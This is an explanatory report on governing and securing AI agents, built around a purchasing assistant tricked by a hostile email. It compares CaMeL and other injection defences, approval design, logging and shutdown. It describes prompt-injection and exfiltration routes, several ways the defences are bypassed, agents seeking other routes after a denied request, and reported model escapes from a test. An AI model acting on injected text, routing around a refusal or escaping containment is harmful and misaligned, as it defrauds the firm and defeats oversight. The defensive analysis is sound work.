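OpenAI recommends giving an agent its own identity, separate from any employee's but linked to the person it is working for. A separate identity lets the firm give the assistant less access than the buyer who uses it, and suspend the assistant without locking the buyer out, though the identity alone blocks nothing. The firm could also allow an action only if both the assistant and the person asking have permission for it.

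Credentials can be narrowed further. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, a request creates a task token that records who asked and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers one action on one resource. For the Brandt request, that might be ten minutes' permission to edit the contact field of one record. The scope has to come from the employee's request, because if the model set it after reading the emails, an attacker could use an email to widen it.

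Short-lived credentials are most useful against theft and accidental reuse. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been harmless if it had expired. Short-lived credentials are less useful against a hostile email, which takes effect during the task, while the credential is valid. OpenAI also warns that stopping a task may not cancel tokens already issued to other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

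### Isolation, network limits and rules in the target system

Isolated execution means running an agent in an environment, often called a sandbox, that restricts which files, programs and networks it can reach. OpenAI points out that a harness does not provide this isolation automatically. A sandbox could have hidden the stray token from the PocketOS agent. It would do less for the purchasing assistant, which works mainly through connectors, because the sandbox has to let requests to the supplier database through, including harmful ones.

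If the harness and the chat window may contact only a short list of servers, a request for an image whose address contains Brandt's prices can't go directly to an attacker's server. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers also stop agents from automatically opening any web address that is not already publicly indexed. This should block an address newly made from private data.

These restrictions don't help if a permitted service forwards the data, as the Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak. Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude might also get past them if the pages it used were in the index. A mail connector can send a contract to a stranger without contacting any new server, so the firm has to restrict recipients separately.

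OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The payment system should enforce payment thresholds, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. These controls then apply to every request, whether it uses the approved connector, a shell command or a stolen token.

A £10,000 limit, though, would not stop a £5,000 payment to the wrong account. *Trident* (2026), which presents a design for secure agents, notes that several payments can each stay under a cap but together exceed it, so the rule also has to keep a running total. A better rule for the purchasing firm might be for the accounts system to hold any payment to an account whose details changed in the past fortnight until a clerk has confirmed the new details by phoning a number that the assistant can't edit.

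### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The limits above restrict what an assistant can do with its tools, but the model that reads strangers' emails still chooses the tool calls. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gives those two jobs to different models. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern and adds software that tracks where each piece of data came from.

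Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a clear account of how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program that sets out the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of tool calls as variables, and the planning model does not see their contents.
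3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no access to privileged tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. Anything computed from that value inherits the label, and a security policy checks the labels before each tool call.

*SPA* (2026) describes a related design in which the quarantined model works without tools or any memory of the plan and must reply in a fixed format.

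For the Brandt request, the planning model might write something like this:

```
emails  = search_mailbox(sender="Brandt Packaging", days=14)
contact = ask_quarantined("Who is the new delivery contact?", emails)
record  = find_supplier("Brandt Packaging")
update_supplier(record, delivery_contact=contact)
send_email(to=record.email, body="We have updated your delivery contact.")
```

The contents of an email can affect the value of `contact`, or which branch the program takes if it has branches, but they can't add a line to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. It depends on the planning model's inputs being trustworthy, including the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description from a hostile connector could still affect the plan.

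### The hostile email in such a design

Suppose the false Brandt email is among the four messages the search returns. The planning model has already written the program and never reads the email. The quarantined model reads it and may be completely deceived, but the most it can do is give a wrong answer about the delivery contact. No line of the program edits bank details, so the interpreter never makes a call to edit them.

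This part of the design can stop many attacks by itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts 144 pairs from a banking test, each combining a user's task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the task. In the other 47, the plan could already contain what the attacker needed, so stopping the attack depended on the data policy.

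The Brandt program has a weakness of the second sort, because the attacker can try to supply a false contact. The firm could write a policy that accepts a new contact only from an email address already on Brandt's record. But the quarantined model read all four emails together, so its answer would carry the labels of all four, including the stranger's. The interpreter would block the update even if the contact was genuine, and the employee would have to make the change by hand. A better program would have the model read each email separately and skip those from unknown senders.

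If the attacker had taken over Brandt's real mailbox, the interpreter would allow the update because the label would be accurate, even though the contact would be false.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving banking, Slack, travel and office work, with attacks hidden in the data the assistant reads. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's own evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user asked the assistant to follow the payment instructions in a document, which the attacker had written. CaMeL's designers considered that case out of scope. In the other, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark counted as an attack.

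Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, call the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL comparatively modest. Other teams that reran CaMeL found a much larger drop. *Trident* reports that, with GPT-4.1 and no attack under way, CaMeL completed 42.3% of the tasks, compared with 82.5% for an undefended agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.4% and 86.6%. None of the attacks on CaMeL succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

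The policies seem to account for much of the loss. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks, it completed 66.7% of them with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. All three reruns were done by researchers promoting a rival design, who had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result. But they agree that strict checks block a lot of legitimate work.

In the *Trident* test, the undefended agent using Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack, so adding CaMeL produced no measurable security gain, and it reduced the share of tasks completed by 40 percentage points. However, the test used a fixed attack, and CaMeL restricts the agent's plan regardless of how an attacker words the injection.

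Fixing the plan in advance works badly when an email determines what has to be done. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content, as in "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. *AgentDyn* (2026), another benchmark of tasks that change as the agent reads, reports that CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models.

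### Designs from 2026

*Trident* lets the email affect the plan only through restricted answers. Its planner never reads untrusted text. It can send a quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a message contains an invoice or which of three approved suppliers sent it. The planner can also direct a tool to use free text without reading that text itself.

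The software measures how much information each answer could give the planner. A choice among *k* options counts as log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer counts as one bit and a choice among three suppliers as about 1.58. Replies that reveal whether a call succeeded may also use one bit each, from a separate budget. If the two budgets are β and σ bits, the attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, with everything else held fixed. The researchers proved this and checked the proof by computer.

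The bound is correct but loose. A typical ReplanInject run used 19–26 bits for answers and 5–10 for replies, and even the lowest total, 24 bits, allows about 16.8 million courses of action. The budgets were set too high to stop anything in the main tests, so the good results came from the policies, human review and hiding the text.

One of *Trident*'s policies is particularly relevant to the purchasing firm. It lets an email determine which approved supplier to pay, but requires the account number to come from the supplier's record. The assistant could undermine this safeguard if it were able to change the record first, so *Trident* treats anything an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted. For example, the assistant could not make a payment today using an account number it had saved last week.

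The table compares results from the *Trident* tests for several designs running GPT-4.1. FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers, also labels data and hides untrusted values from its planner. The last column assumes that a person approved every request, which is the worst case for designs that require approval.

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks on ReplanInject |
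|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| *Trident* | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

ReplanInject comes from the same team as *Trident* and suits *Trident*'s design, but *Trident* didn't do best in every comparison. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of the attacked ReplanInject runs and *Trident* completed 64.4%, although FIDES requested approval more often.

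Progent, another defence, has a model write a policy from the user's request and update it as tool results arrive. An attacker who plants text in those results can therefore try to get the model to widen the policy. In the same tests, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0–41.8% of ReplanInject runs, depending on the model, when the testers approved every policy update.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, tests its program on simulated tools before running it on real ones. The program can also declare in advance which untrusted data it will rely on. Using GPT-5.2 and with its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both against a request to pay whatever a file specified.

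*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) leaves the agent's usual loop in place and mainly checks each action's destination. Many tools return values such as an email's sender or a payment's recipient in labelled fields, whereas an injected instruction usually arrives in free text. The software allows a message or payment if the user named the destination or a read-only tool returned it in one of those fields. A few fixed rules and a second model handle some of the exceptions.

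None of 2,847 attempts using AgentDojo's standard attack redirected the defended agent's actions to the attacker's target. The defended agent completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% undefended. However, the models were small or old, and the undefended rate was already low, so a defence had less room to reduce it. A stranger who emails the purchasing team also controls one of the labelled fields, the sender's address. Lim and colleagues tested attacker control of such a field in 126 cases, but only one of those attacks worked on the undefended agent, so the test is weak evidence that the defence blocks them.

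### What gets past these designs

The most important gap is false information in a place where the task allows outside information. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that keep the agent's action the same but change a value in it, such as a payment's recipient. Without a defence, 93.06% of these attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B. Marking the untrusted text reduced this only to 69.44%, presumably because the text often contained no suspicious command for the model to ignore.

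CaMeL's policies cut the rate of successful attacks to 0.69%, but the agent completed only 43.75% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.28% without a defence. Wang and colleagues' defence relies on a model to judge which sources may determine which values for a given request, so its protection is less certain than a fixed rule's. It allowed 9.03% of attacks, and the agent completed 82.64% of ordinary tasks. A firm choosing between the two would have to decide how many ordinary tasks it would give up for each additional attack stopped.

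Labels can't establish that a permitted source is telling the truth. If the purchasing team asks for a summary of three suppliers' quotations, one supplier can lie about its delivery times without writing any instructions to the assistant. *Trident* acknowledges that it doesn't stop misleading summaries, and that even a yes-or-no answer can trigger a harmful action if the policy permits that action.

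Mistakes in the tracking software can leave gaps too. Garby and colleagues describe a program that leaks whether an account balance is above some figure. It sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL does not label the variable as secret, because it bases its labels only on the steps that actually run. The program can then email the result to a stranger. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter with machine-checked proofs to rule out flaws of this kind.

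Protection can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The agent in charge then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The agents had no data policies in this test, but CaMeL is supposed to protect their plans even without such policies. Sending instructions and data through separate channels fixed the problem.

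Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to them, but fake cookie banners and altered pixels got past its checks.

### Human approval

The harness can wait for a person's approval before taking actions that are useful but too risky to automate. OpenAI's guide recommends an independent check before actions such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers. The purchasing firm might require approval for new bank details, changes to any telephone number that accounts staff use to verify those details, and attachments going outside the firm. It could let searches and internal summaries run without approval.

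Labelling data by its source can reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that an agent tracking where data came from needs approval only when a tool call would break its policy. A confirmation message with fixed wording could go automatically to an address on file, while the same message to an address found in an email would wait for approval.

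The person approving an action has to see what it will do. OpenAI says the request should show the proposed effect, the record or system affected, and the destination, as well as the name of the service. "Allow the assistant to use the supplier database?" is of little use to a buyer. A better request would show that approval would let the assistant replace the account ending 4417 with one ending 9082, and that the new number came from an email from an unknown address. *Trident* marks untrusted values in this way.

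Even an accurate description of the action may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Emailing a contract to Brandt's address on file looks fine unless the buyer knows the assistant changed that address an hour earlier.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action. Approving `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

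People also get used to approving requests. Earlier research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* found that few people pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they likewise became less careful with AI agents over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

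*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not explain the effect (some cases involved both). The figures cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents damage, but they do show that people often switch it off.

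It is easy to understand why people approve requests without reading them. If a purchasing team approves 40 changes a week and receives one successful injection a year, about one request in 2,000 is an attack, so someone who approves everything will be right almost every time. Even in *Trident*'s attacked ReplanInject runs, only 5.7–8.8% of the approval requests showed the attacker's call. No attack succeeded if reviewers rejected all of those requests, but up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded if they approved everything.

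Fewer approval requests should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that letting its coding agent, Claude Code, act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Another option is to let a second model approve routine actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this is often the only alternative to repeated requests that commercial agents offer, and that users may have little control over it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests in which automated reviewers missed some cases where agents exceeded their permissions.

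A firm can also test whether people check requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how quickly people approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. It also suggests planting harmless but wrong requests, which the software blocks before they take effect. If the purchasing team approved a planted change to a supplier's bank account, the firm would know that its assistant was effectively acting alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and deliberately adding friction, such as an extra step before approval. These are sensible ideas, but more friction could also encourage people to turn approvals off.

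According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents often look for another way to finish a task after someone denies a request. If a buyer refuses to let the assistant email a contract, the assistant might put it in a shared folder instead. The firm therefore needs a limit on sharing contracts externally that applies to every tool the assistant uses.

### What the limits cost

The clearest drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks, as CaMeL's task-completion rates show. Extra models also take time and money. A ReplanInject run with *Trident* cost $0.10–$0.24, compared with $0.005–$0.045 for an undefended agent, and took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 or 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. Those delays would hardly matter for a change of delivery contact. Waiting for a person could take much longer, especially if the request arrived overnight.

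OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards less closely managed tools. The Australian Government gave a similar warning about restrictive chatbot policies in its guidance. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens, and it has a commercial interest in customers keeping its products easy to use. But the concern is reasonable, because an employee who switches from the approved assistant to a personal one is no longer covered by any of the limits the firm has set. OpenAI suggests telling people which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

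Most firms can't simply switch on a design like CaMeL. *How Agents Ask for Permission* examined five commercial agents and found they largely lacked the strictly enforced, low-effort permissions that researchers have proposed. A firm that rents its assistant can still narrow the assistant's access token, restrict recipients and add rules to its own accounts system.

Some of these limits would slow the purchasing team much more than others. If the assistant couldn't edit bank details, a buyer would lose a few minutes on the rare occasions when a supplier changed banks. If every outgoing email needed approval, the team might lose much of the time the assistant saves, and someone might start pasting suppliers' messages into a personal chatbot instead.

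## What rules for assistants that act need to cover

The purchasing firm could enforce its generative AI policy perfectly and still have nobody responsible for the assistant, no list of the supplier fields it may edit and no agreed way to switch it off. Technical limits can close some of these gaps, but someone has to decide which limits to use and check that they still work.

### The usual clauses and the risks they miss

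The table shows whether each of the four most common policy clauses, as usually worded, covers each kind of risk. A clause "covers" a risk if it addresses that risk, even if some employees ignore the clause.

| Risk | Banned data | Approved tools | Human review | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste confidential data into a public chatbot | Covers | Covers | Silent | Covers |
| Prompt injection | Silent | Partly | Partly | Silent |
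| Data leakage through tools | Silent | Partly | Partly | Silent |
| Misuse of authority, with or without an attacker | Silent | Silent | Partly | Partly |
| Connectors and add-ons | Silent | Partly | Silent | Silent |
| Stored memory | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

An approved-tools clause can steer staff towards a product with a more resistant model, and it covers connectors if the firm's list includes them. Human review helps when a person sends the email or approves the edit, but it can't stop an image from loading or undo a change that has already taken effect.

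Staff training usually covers prompt writing, which might have led the employee to explain what "tidy up the duplicates" meant, but it rarely covers the text an assistant reads for itself. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends updating staff training to cover agents and basing it on situations each role may face. For example, a buyer could practise reading approval requests, and an accounts clerk could practise checking new bank details by telephone.

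A few policies already do better than the table suggests, including Socitm's template and the Cambridge software team's policy.

### An owner and a list of permitted actions

OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist for heads of security. The steps are to keep an inventory of agents, rank them by potential impact, set conditions for expanding their access, limit their authority to the task, test safeguards with malicious input, reassess after changes and plan how to intervene.

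The inventory should include pilots and record each agent's accountable owner, its purpose, what it can reach and what it can do. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, also suggests recording how each agent authenticates. This would help the firm find the credentials it needs to cancel in an emergency.

The purchasing assistant's owner should probably be the head of purchasing, who knows what the job requires, with IT running the controls. Many organisations seem not to have settled who is responsible for their AI systems. In poll results ISACA (2026) released in March, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 18% named the head of IT or technology, and 20% did not know.

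An inventory is only useful if it is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. In the past year, 82% had discovered unknown agents, although 68% were highly confident that they knew what agents they had. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so an abandoned agent might keep its credentials. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

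The firm also needs to list what the assistant may do in each system. "Approved for the supplier database" is too vague, because the same connector might search, change and delete records. A better entry would allow the assistant to read all supplier records, edit delivery contacts and change nothing else.

### Actions that need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that the people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, should decide when it needs approval. The agencies suggest classifying actions by likelihood, potential impact and how easy they are to reverse.

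This firm would do better to require an independent check for agent actions that are hard to reverse than for every change to a record. A wrong delivery contact might lead to a telephone call and a late pallet, but the firm may never recover a payment to a criminal's account. OpenAI advises requiring an independent check before an agent changes records. Taken literally, that would mean approving every new delivery contact, and the purchasing team might soon stop reading the requests.

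In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they happen. That share may be high enough, since many actions don't need approval. A more worrying result is that 20% did not know how people in their organisation oversee AI decisions.

### New connectors and later changes

One named role should decide which connectors the firm adds. The rule should explicitly include skills, plugins and permission for outside AI tools to use work accounts, because employees may not think of these as "tools".

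The Five Eyes agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions. A version number is less useful for a connector that runs on its publisher's servers, because the publisher may change the connector without issuing a new number. The firm therefore also needs a rule for reviewing changes.

OpenAI advises a review whenever an agent gains new tools, data or autonomy, or runs in a new environment. Any new action should stay disabled until its owner has reviewed it. The organisation should also review a change of model, as Socitm's template requires, because a newer model may be more vulnerable to injected instructions than the old one.

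### Logs that connect an action to a task

A log entry showing only that the purchasing assistant edited Brandt's record at 10:42 doesn't help much, because the assistant edits supplier records every day. A better entry would also show that a named buyer had asked for a new delivery contact, that the assistant had read four emails, and that it had replaced the account ending 4417 with one ending 9082. Anyone reading it could see that the action did not match the request.

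OpenAI's minimum log includes the person who started the work, the agent, the task, the action and its destination, any approvals and the result. It should also include relevant context, with sensitive content removed or minimised. Copying every email into the log would create another store of suppliers' prices and personal details, so the firm could record each message's reference number instead.

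The assistant should also have no permission to change its own log. The Five Eyes agencies recommend this, and also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Many organisations appear unable to trace what their AI agents do. In a survey of 285 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments, and 21% kept a real-time inventory of agents. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey. Another Cloud Security Alliance study, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), commissioned by the security vendor Aembit, found that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

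### Why stopping and revoking are separate

A firm needs to be able both to stop an agent's current work and to cancel the credentials that give it access, because doing one does not guarantee the other.

Suppose someone in accounts notices on Thursday that Brandt Packaging Northern has new bank details, and IT stops the session from the assistant's control panel. The harness makes no more calls for that task, but the token it used for the supplier database may still be valid. If new emails trigger the assistant, the next supplier's email could start another session with the same access. An attacker who had copied the token could also keep using it without the assistant.

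If IT revokes the database token but leaves the session running, the assistant can no longer edit supplier records. However, it still has access to the mailbox and might send the wrong details to both Brandt companies. Another service may also finish a job it accepted before IT revoked the token.

The two steps may also happen in different places. The purchasing firm rents its harness, so the stop button is probably in the provider's product, while some of the credentials belong to the firm's own database. The person who can do one step may lack permission to do the other.

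Neither step repairs the damage. OpenAI divides incident response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Here, recovery would include restoring the bank details, holding Friday's payments and deleting any false note from the assistant's memory. OpenAI also recommends deciding in advance what must happen before the agent can resume work.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August and plans to replace it with formal guidance. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the advice includes having a way to shut systems down quickly in an emergency.

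Few organisations seem to have practised shutting down an AI system. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% had such a process and tested it regularly.

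In a poll reported by ISACA (2026), 59% of the 681 European respondents did not know how long shutting down an AI system would take, and 21% said half an hour or less. Some of the 59% may still work somewhere that could stop one in five minutes. The question covered AI systems of all kinds, and some respondents, such as auditors, may never need to stop one. ISACA overlooks this when it suggests that AI systems at most organisations could run unchecked for over half an hour.

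The 12% figure is more revealing, because a firm can't be sure a shutdown works until it has tried one. The purchasing firm could run the assistant on a batch of dummy supplier records, stop it halfway and check whether the old token still works. OpenAI suggests that firms run two other drills before giving agents broad autonomy, one with a compromised tool or connector and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

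### The Five Eyes guidance

The most detailed official advice on these rules is the Five Eyes agencies' joint guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 1 May. It groups the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only when it starts.
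- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** an error or attack spreads between connected agents, tools and data.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out why the system did something or who should answer for it.

The categories overlap, as one of the guidance's scenarios shows. An organisation has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked earlier. The attacker then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario illustrates a configuration risk but also involves excessive privileges and a structure that lets the attack spread.

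An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, including strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, an isolated environment, checks on suppliers' components, threat modelling and a regularly tested incident response plan. Most of the list would apply to any business software.

One item is harder to apply to an agent: the owner should use only components they fully understand and whose risks they accept. Few buyers of a language model could claim to understand it fully, and the guidance warns that an agent's decisions can be opaque.

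The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They suggest considering other solutions first, such as dropping a process that isn't worth automating. The purchasing firm, for example, could give suppliers a web form to update their delivery contacts. Ordinary software could then check the new contact and save it without a language model reading anyone's email.

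### Low-risk tasks only, or wider access over time?

The purchasing assistant reads contracts and negotiated prices and can change bank details, so the firm would struggle to describe the assistant's work as low-risk and non-sensitive. A strict reading of the guidance would rule out most of the tasks the firm bought the assistant to do.

OpenAI has no equivalent limit. It suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and narrow access, then considering wider access as a firm gathers evidence that its limits work. Before each expansion, the security team should confirm what new authority the agent will get, who approved it, and whether monitoring and recovery will still be adequate. OpenAI's main argument against excessive restriction is that it discourages adoption or pushes staff towards less closely managed tools.

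The Five Eyes agencies give a different reason for caution, arguing that reliable validation of agents is "nearly impossible" because testing methods are still developing, are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. If that is right, a firm could collect months of encouraging evidence and still not know whether its assistant was safe. For example, a thousand correct delivery contacts would show very little about how the assistant handles a carefully written attack.

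The two positions overlap, because the agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages and rolling them back after failures. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand as confidence and assurance matured. It gave this advice just after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

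The main disagreement is about who decides when to move beyond low-risk tasks. Under OpenAI's approach, each firm can decide from its own evidence. The agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards have matured across the field. OpenAI earns more money when firms use agents more. The agencies would be criticised after a serious breach, but would lose nothing if a purchasing team had to write its emails without an agent.

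The purchasing firm could reasonably follow OpenAI for actions that are easy to check and reverse. It might let the assistant draft replies for a month, then edit delivery contacts. The evidence for giving it more access should come from attempts to break the limits as well as from ordinary use. For bank details, the agencies' caution is more convincing, because letting the assistant handle them would save a buyer only a few minutes and could lose the firm a full payment.

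### Do existing policies already cover this?

A head of IT might object that the firm needs no new rules for agents because its access-control policy already requires least privilege, its procurement policy covers suppliers, and its incident policy covers the response when something goes wrong.

The agencies partly agree, since they describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and recommend managing their risks within existing cyber security frameworks. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, says in its European release that the tools to govern AI responsibly "already exist".

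Suppose the purchasing firm has all three policies and follows them in the usual way. Buyers may edit supplier records, so IT gives the assistant the same permission. The procurement team checks the provider's security and contract. The false Brandt email then arrives, and the assistant, an approved product, uses its approved permission to change the bank details. The incident policy has no effect yet because nobody has noticed anything wrong.

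Applying least privilege more strictly would have prevented this, since the assistant only needed to edit delivery contacts. An old rule against payment fraud would also have helped, if it required the accounts team to phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account. So the objection is right about much of the problem.

Other gaps remain even if the firm applies its policies strictly:

- Access-control policies usually grant permissions by role, so they may not show whether an action serves the task that an employee requested.
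- A procurement policy may never apply to a free connector, because the firm buys nothing.
- A change-control policy covers changes the firm makes, but a publisher can add new actions to a connector without asking.
- An incident policy may tell IT to disable a user's account, but this might not stop an agent's running session or cancel every token it holds.

The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. Policies for employees can leave a lot unsaid. For example, most purchasing staff know without a written rule that they shouldn't replace a supplier's bank details because of one odd email.

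Some organisations also have sound policies but don't apply them to agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Strata paid for, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, although security advice has long favoured credentials that expire. In a survey that the identity software company Okta commissioned for its *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), only 34% of 292 executives said their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents as to people. Okta considers identical controls a minimum and recommends treating agents like privileged insiders with their own detailed permissions.

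The firm could add a clause on agents to each existing policy and link to those clauses from the generative AI policy, so that a buyer can find the rules in one place. It probably doesn't need a separate policy for agents.

### How many policies mention agents?

There are few good figures on how many organisations have rules for assistants that act. The US employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 executives, in-house lawyers and human resources staff. It found that 68% of their organisations had a formal AI policy, 55% had a formal review process for AI tools or uses, and 54% restricted what staff could enter. Littler does not report how many limited which systems a tool can access. The closest measure it reports is a limit on using AI for certain functions or decisions, which 41% had.

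Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) asked more specifically about connectors. Of 1,253 security and IT professionals, 8% said their organisation had policies governing the Model Context Protocol, the standard that many connectors use. A firm could have rules on agents that don't mention the protocol, so the 8% figure probably understates how many have rules. The report also found that 31% relied mainly on written rules to enforce their AI security policies, and only 9% could reliably stop a risky agent action before it happened.

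Netskope, which sells products for controlling AI use, supported the report, and some of the report's conclusions go further than its data. For example, it suggests that bans lead people to use agents secretly, citing the 10% of respondents who said their organisation prohibited agents and the 23% who reported unauthorised use. But these appear to be alternative answers to one question, since the five answers add up to 100%. If so, the two figures describe different organisations and can't show what a ban causes.

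Broader questions produce very different results. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found that 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders said they had a mature governance model for agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security funded, 66% of respondents reported clear guardrails for agents. A guardrail could be much less than a full governance model, and respondents in both surveys judged their own organisations.

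Having a policy also doesn't mean staff know what it requires. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives called their AI policies very clear, but 57% of office workers found them unclear, hard to find or missing.

### Rules for the purchasing assistant

The firm could start by adding the following rules to its existing data-entry rule. Rules marked "software" depend on a technical control, and those marked "people" depend on staff to carry them out.

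| Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| The head of purchasing owns the assistant, and IT keeps its inventory entry up to date. | People |
| The assistant may edit delivery contacts but no other field in a supplier's record. | Software |
| Accounts holds payments to any account changed in the past 14 days until a clerk has telephoned the supplier on a number the assistant can't edit. | Software for the hold, people for the call |
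| The assistant may send fixed-wording confirmations to addresses it can't edit. A buyer must approve every other email to an outsider. | Software for the pause, people for the decision |
| Only IT may add connectors and skills, or let outside AI tools use work accounts. | Software |
| New connector actions stay off until the owner has reviewed them. The owner also reviews any change of model. | Software for the block, people for the review |
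| Stored memory stays off. | Software |
| The log records the employee, task, action, and old and new values. The assistant can't edit the log. | Software |
| Anyone in purchasing or accounts can ask IT to stop the assistant. IT ends its sessions, turns off its triggers and revokes its tokens, and practises doing so twice a year. | People, using software controls |

Some rented products may lack the settings these rules need. If the supplier database can't limit the assistant to one field, for example, a staff policy won't help, because no employee makes the edit. An instruction to the assistant would help only as long as the model followed it. Until the database can enforce the limit, the firm should give the assistant read-only access and have a buyer enter new delivery contacts by hand.
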